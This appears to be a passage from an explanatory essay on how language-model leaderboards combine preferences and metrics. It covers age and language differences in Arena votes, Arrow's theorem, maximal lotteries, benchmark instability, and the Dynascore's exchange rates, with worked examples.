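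Rankings differed most by age. On average, a model's rank within an age group was 2.8 places from its overall rank, compared with 1.5 places for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Among Americans, Mistral's Magistral Medium came first with those aged 18–34 but fifth with those aged 55 and over. Among Britons, it came second with the younger group and tenth with the older one. The researchers work for Prolific, which recruits people for online studies and so has a commercial interest in showing that the choice of participants matters.

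A shift of 2.8 places is modest, though. If the age groups' rankings were unrelated to the overall one, the average difference among 28 models would be about 9.3 places. Many of the lower-ranked models were also statistically indistinguishable, so a small change in votes could move them several places. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a 95.6% probability of being the best overall, so a company choosing a model for the general public could reasonably have picked it. A company whose customers were mostly young Americans had a reason to try Magistral as well.

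Differences between languages can be sharper. Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, divided Arena's votes by the language of the prompt. For the five pairs of models with the most disagreement, two language groups drawn at random preferred different models 42–47% of the time. Claude Opus 4 Thinking was stronger overall than Gemini 2.0 Flash, for example, but voters who wrote in languages other than English tended to prefer Flash. Disagreement over a typical pair is smaller.

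### Where people agree, and what votes can't reveal

People agree much more about the importance of some qualities than others. Before the conversations, Kirk and colleagues asked participants to rate the importance of various qualities from 0 to 100. Factuality, fluency and helpfulness each averaged between 86 and 89, with little spread. Alignment with the user's values averaged 54, and ratings varied widely. A common ranking for factual accuracy would therefore suit most people better than a common ranking for how a model discusses religion.

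People who agree in a survey may still disagree about particular answers. What participants called important beforehand correlated only weakly with the reasons they later gave for choosing an answer. Participants also rated answers differently when they had similar questions, such as the seven religious and seven irreligious participants who all asked something close to "Does God exist?"

Comparisons between existing models may also understate how much people differ, because people can choose only from the answers they see. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 everyday prompts and picked the best of four answers to each. The researchers had prepared two of the answers to reflect opposite values and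 a third to be balanced. Someone grieving, for example, might prefer an answer that affirms their faith or one that simply says healing takes time.

In all five countries, the average person's choices were close to balanced, but many people leaned clearly towards one side or the other. The models varied far less. When 21 of them answered the same prompts in English, almost all their answers leaned towards secular values and individual self-expression. Zhang and colleagues estimate that this matched the preferences of only 41% of people. In 60–80% of cases, none of four answers from the same model leaned towards tradition, or towards economic and physical security.

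If two chatbots both give a secular answer, a vote between them can't show that the voter wanted a religious one. Zhang and colleagues got more varied answers by asking one model for four answers that represent diverse values. This raised the share of sets of answers with at least one traditional answer from 15% to 60%. They used this method to collect 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people, two-thirds of them in languages other than English. The comparisons show which answers people prefer, but don't rank models for each group.

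### Why rankings can't always be merged

Suppose three colleagues must share one model, and they rank the candidates like this:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | A | B | C |
| Ben | B | C | A |
| Chloe | C | A | B |

Ana and Chloe prefer A to B, Ana and Ben prefer B to C, and Ben and Chloe prefer C to A. Each comparison is decided by two votes to one, so the majority's preferences form a cycle. Whichever model the three choose, two of them would prefer the same other model.

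Kenneth Arrow proved that no other way of combining rankings fully escapes such problems. If there are at least three options, no rule for turning people's rankings into one group ranking can meet all of these conditions:

- It produces a ranking whatever combination of preferences people have.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, the group ranking puts it higher.
- The group's order of any two options depends only on how people rank those two.
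- There is no one person whose preferences always decide the result.

*Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) classifies this as a trade-off theorem because a voting rule can have some of the desirable properties but not all of them.

Some groups of users avoid cycles, which is consistent with the theorem. Suppose we can line the models up from the most accurate to the fastest, and each user likes a model less the further it is from their favourite. With an odd number of users, the middle user's favourite then beats every other model by majority vote. The solicitor and the shop fit this pattern, but Chloe doesn't because she likes both ends of the line better than the middle. Cycles can occur when users differ in several ways at once, such as how much they care about accuracy, speed and tone.

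Bradley–Terry scores cannot show a cycle in users' preferences. Khalaf and colleagues give an example in which Spanish speakers prefer Model 1 to Model 2, Model 2 to Model 3, and Model 3 to Model 1, each by 80% to 20%. If each pair gets the same number of votes, all three models get the same score, so the formula predicts that each has a 50% chance of beating either of the others. Khalaf and colleagues also note that adding a duplicate of a model can change a Bradley–Terry ranking.

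They suggest choosing a set of winners instead. They start with a maximal lottery, which gives each model a probability such that a model drawn with those probabilities is expected to win at least half of the votes against any rival. In the Spanish cycle, each model gets one-third. If English speakers prefer Model 1 to both others, it gets 100% in their lottery.

Combining the two groups makes the result sensitive to their relative sizes. Suppose English speakers also prefer Model 2 to Model 3, with all their preferences split 80% to 20% as well. If they make up 51% of the voters, Model 1 gets all the probability. If they make up 49%, Model 3 gets almost half of it, although English speakers vote against Model 3 four times out of five.

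Khalaf and colleagues therefore propose a robust lottery, which maximises the win rate in whichever group it serves worst. On Arena's data, the ordinary lottery picked only Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the robust one also included DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4. Few people would want a chatbot chosen at random, so the models in the robust lottery are more useful as a shortlist. Someone who knows they will write in Polish would do better to look at the votes on Polish prompts.

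### Benchmarks as elections

The same difficulty arises when a benchmark combines several tasks. *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) treats models as candidates and tasks as voters. It distinguishes benchmarks that average the models' scores from those that combine the rankings from each task, and applies Arrow's theorem to the second kind.

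When a ranking averages each model's place across tasks, adding a new model can reverse the order of two others. Suppose Model A beats Model B on three tasks out of five, so A's average place is 1.4 and B's is 1.6. Someone then adds Model C, which comes last on those three tasks and second, behind B and ahead of A, on the other two. A's average place becomes 1.8 and B's is still 1.6, so B takes the lead although neither A nor B has changed.

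Averaging scores avoids this problem, but it assumes that a point on one task is worth as much as a point on another. The irrelevant changes listed in the documentation for Zhang and Hardt's software, Social Foundations of Computation's *BenchBench* (2024), include adding weak models and changing a metric in ways that shouldn't matter.

Zhang and Hardt measured how much such changes affected seven benchmarks that average scores and eleven that combine rankings. The more the tasks differed in how they ranked the models, the more sensitive the overall ranking was. This makes sense because if every task put the models in the same order, any reasonable average would too. A single benchmark meant to represent many kinds of user is therefore likely to have an unstable ranking, because the tasks that make it representative also tend to rank models differently.

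### The Dynascore

A leaderboard can instead keep the measurements the same for everyone and let each user decide how to combine them. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky proposed this in 2020, and a year later Ethayarajh helped build a leaderboard that did it. *Dynaboard* (Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) describes the platform. Developers submit their models to it, so every model runs on the same data and hardware. The platform measures accuracy (or a similar score, such as F1), speed, memory use, fairness and robustness, and combines them into a figure called the Dynascore.

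The first of the method's four steps is to express every quality so that more is better. For example, memory used becomes memory saved, the maximum available minus what the model uses.

The second step borrows the indifference curve from economics. If we plot models by accuracy and memory saved, an indifference curve joins the points a user considers equally good. The curve slopes downwards because a model with less of one quality must have more of the other to be equally good. Its slope gives the rate at which the user would exchange the two. Someone who would give up half a gigabyte of saved memory for one more point of accuracy values each gigabyte saved as much as two points of accuracy.

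Nobody has measured these curves, so the third step is to estimate an exchange rate from the models themselves. Ma and colleagues sort the models by accuracy and compare each one with the next. If M is the other quality, such as memory saved, then:

Rate for M = average of |difference in M| / |difference in accuracy|

The last step is to divide each quality by its rate, which converts it into points of accuracy, and take a weighted sum:

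Dynascore = Σ *w*_M · M / (rate for M)

Accuracy is already in the right units, so its rate is 1. By default, accuracy has half the total weight and the other four qualities have an eighth each. Users can change the weights and see a new ranking immediately.

Ma and colleagues demonstrated this on sentiment analysis, the task of judging whether a text such as a review is positive or negative. They compared six models and a baseline that always gives the same answer. The table shows four of the models, with their Dynascores in brackets. The last column gives more weight to speed and memory.

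| Model | F1 | Texts per second | Memory used (GB) | Default rank | Rank with new weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 76.07 | 7.50 | 4.80 | 1st (71.31) | 1st (31.10) |
| RoBERTa | 73.74 | 8.95 | 4.14 | 2nd (70.11) | 2nd (30.80) |
| ALBERT | 70.61 | 10.24 | 2.04 | 4th (68.73) | 4th (30.38) |
| FastText | 53.32 | 32.54 | 1.69 | 7th (57.39) | 3rd (30.54) |

FastText, a much simpler and older model, rises from last place to third. That ranking could suit someone sorting millions of reviews on a cheap computer who needs only a rough idea of the overall mood. For most other purposes, an F1 of 53% would be too low at any speed, but in a weighted sum, enough speed can make up for any number of mistakes.

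As a remedy for search engine rankings, Santhanam, Saad-Falcon and colleagues (2022), in *Moving Beyond Downstream Task Accuracy for Information Retrieval Benchmarking*, suggest first removing any system that falls below a minimum accuracy or exceeds a maximum cost or waiting time, then applying the Dynascore to the rest.

### Whose exchange rates are they?

The exchange rates are the weakest part of the Dynascore because they come from the models that developers happen to submit, not from what users want. Ma and colleagues describe the rates as only a starting point and expect users to adjust the weights. But the weights apply to quantities that the rates have already converted, so users can't tell what trade-offs their weights imply without knowing the rates.

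We can calculate the memory rate from the published sentiment results. DeBERTa and RoBERTa differ by 2.33 points of F1 and 0.66 GB, which is 0.28 GB per point. The average over all six neighbouring pairs is 2.42 GB per point. Since F1 has four times the weight of memory by default, one point of F1 counts as much as 9.7 GB of memory. None of the seven systems uses that much, so eliminating a model's memory use would raise its score by less than one extra point of F1 would. The default ranking follows F1, except that the baseline ranks above FastText.

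Adding a model can also change the rates abruptly. T5, another model in the comparison, scores 73.20 and uses 9.06 GB. It scores 0.54 points less than RoBERTa and uses 4.92 GB more, so this pair contributes a rate of 9.1 GB per point, by far the largest of the six. Yet RoBERTa is better on both measures, so there is no trade-off between memory and accuracy. The method treats the differences as a trade-off anyway because it ignores their direction.

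Suppose a user cares only about F1 and memory, and gives them weights of 40% and 60%. These are the scores by Ma and colleagues' formula, with 16 GB as the maximum memory:

| | Without T5 | With T5 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory rate (GB per point) | 0.68 | 2.42 |
| ALBERT | 40.6 | 31.7 |
| DeBERTa | 40.4 | 33.2 |

For this user, ALBERT ranks above DeBERTa until someone submits T5, which reverses their order. The user would never choose T5, since DeBERTa is more accurate and uses less memory. Arrow's third condition rules out this kind of reversal. It happens because the user's weights imply that a point of F1 is worth 0.45 GB of memory before T5 is submitted and 1.6 GB afterwards, although the user's needs haven't changed.

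Ma and colleagues acknowledge that Dynascores change as developers add models. A simple solution would be to ask users for the exchange rate itself, such as how much memory they would give up for one more point, because their answer would not depend on which models were submitted. In the solicitor's ranking, for example, each second of waiting subtracts 0.1 units however many models there are. Arrow's theorem is not an obstacle here because the ranking is for only one person.

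### Learning the weights from preferences

Users who can't say how much of one quality they would trade for another may still know which models they prefer. Gutierrez and colleagues tested BenchAlign, a method that uses a preferred ranking of models to calculate how much each benchmark question should count.

Each model has a list of marks, one for every question, and its score is the weighted sum of those marks. Training adjusts the weights so that whenever model *i* ranks above model *j* in the preferred order, *i* also gets the higher score. For each such pair, the penalty that training tries to reduce is:

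log(1 + e^−(*s*ᵢ − *s*ⱼ))

Here *s*ᵢ and *s*ⱼ are the two scores. The penalty is close to zero when *i* is far ahead and grows when *j* is ahead. Fitting a Bradley–Terry model to votes uses the same calculation, except that here the scores have to come from the benchmark questions. The weights can therefore rank models that were not in the original list.

How well this worked for large models depended heavily on the target. The highest and lowest correlations, 0.71 and 0.33, were both with rankings by helpfulness, and using only the most closely related task gave 0.31 in the case where the method gave 0.33. Changing the weights can't add information that the questions didn't collect, so the method needs a benchmark that already has some relation to what the user wants, as Gutierrez and colleagues conclude.

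The two reward models scored answers to the same prompts but produced different helpfulness rankings, which is also a reason to be cautious about using reward models in place of people.

BenchAlign would also be hard for one person to use. Gutierrez and colleagues needed about 1,000 models and 5,000 questions for good results when they didn't know in advance which models were most informative. The best groups of 20 or fewer models did about as well as the full set, but the researchers could identify them only afterwards. A practitioner who already has a reliable ranking of 1,000 models would need a benchmark mainly to judge new ones. The method seems better suited to an organisation that collects preferences from many similar users, such as a hospital group.

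### Personal rankings or a common one?

The usual argument for a common ranking is that it saves effort. Most people won't set five weights before choosing a chatbot, so whoever sets the default weights still decides what most users see. But rough weights may be good enough. Santhanam and colleagues tried many combinations of weights for accuracy, cost and waiting time on four kinds of search system. On one of their two tests, versions of a system called ColBERTv2 generally won as long as accuracy mattered most, and a cheaper system, BT-SPLADE-L, generally won when cost and waiting time mattered much more. Users who know which of these priorities they share don't need exact weights. A leaderboard could offer a few ready-made rankings, such as one for people who need quick answers and another for people who can wait.

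Personal rankings change how developers can manipulate the results. When there is only one ranking, every developer knows what to optimise, as the contest over Arena's votes showed. A developer can't target every personal ranking at once, but can search for weights that put its own model first and advertise that result. Ma and colleagues recommend that anyone who reports a Dynascore also report the weights, the model's rank and the other models' scores, which makes such a choice easier to spot. Neither kind of ranking prevents developers from training on the test questions, because that distorts the measurements before anyone weights them.

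A common ranking also lets people compare results. A colleague's report that a model came third means little unless both people know which weights produced the ranking, and researchers who follow progress over several years need a measure that stays the same. But people can meet these needs by sharing the measurements, even if they rank the models differently. A table of accuracy, price and waiting time is equally useful to the solicitor and the shop.

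Giving each user a separate ranking also avoids having to decide whose preferences to follow. When an organisation must choose one model for everyone, an average can hide a loss to a minority, as in the example where 70% of voters slightly preferred a chatbot that served the rest badly. Similarly, in Kirk and colleagues' American sample, letting 100 white participants choose the model seemed to give slightly better results for the population as a whole than letting 100 representative participants choose, but worse results for people who weren't white.

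Letting users set the weights works only when they bear the consequences themselves, which isn't true of a company that screens job applicants. Ma and colleagues write that an evaluation with several metrics "simply must include fairness", but their leaderboard lets any user ignore it. Even a high weight wouldn't guarantee fair treatment, because a model could make up for a poor fairness score with speed. Their fairness measure also checks only whether a model's answers stay the same when the evaluators change names or genders in the text, so the baseline that always gives the same answer gets a perfect 100.

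Santhanam and colleagues suggest filtering models by cost and accuracy. A similar filter could set the minimum standard that job applicants need by removing any hiring model that misjudges one group too often, before the company ranks the remaining models by its own weights. This would require a better fairness test than one that a model can pass by ignoring its input.
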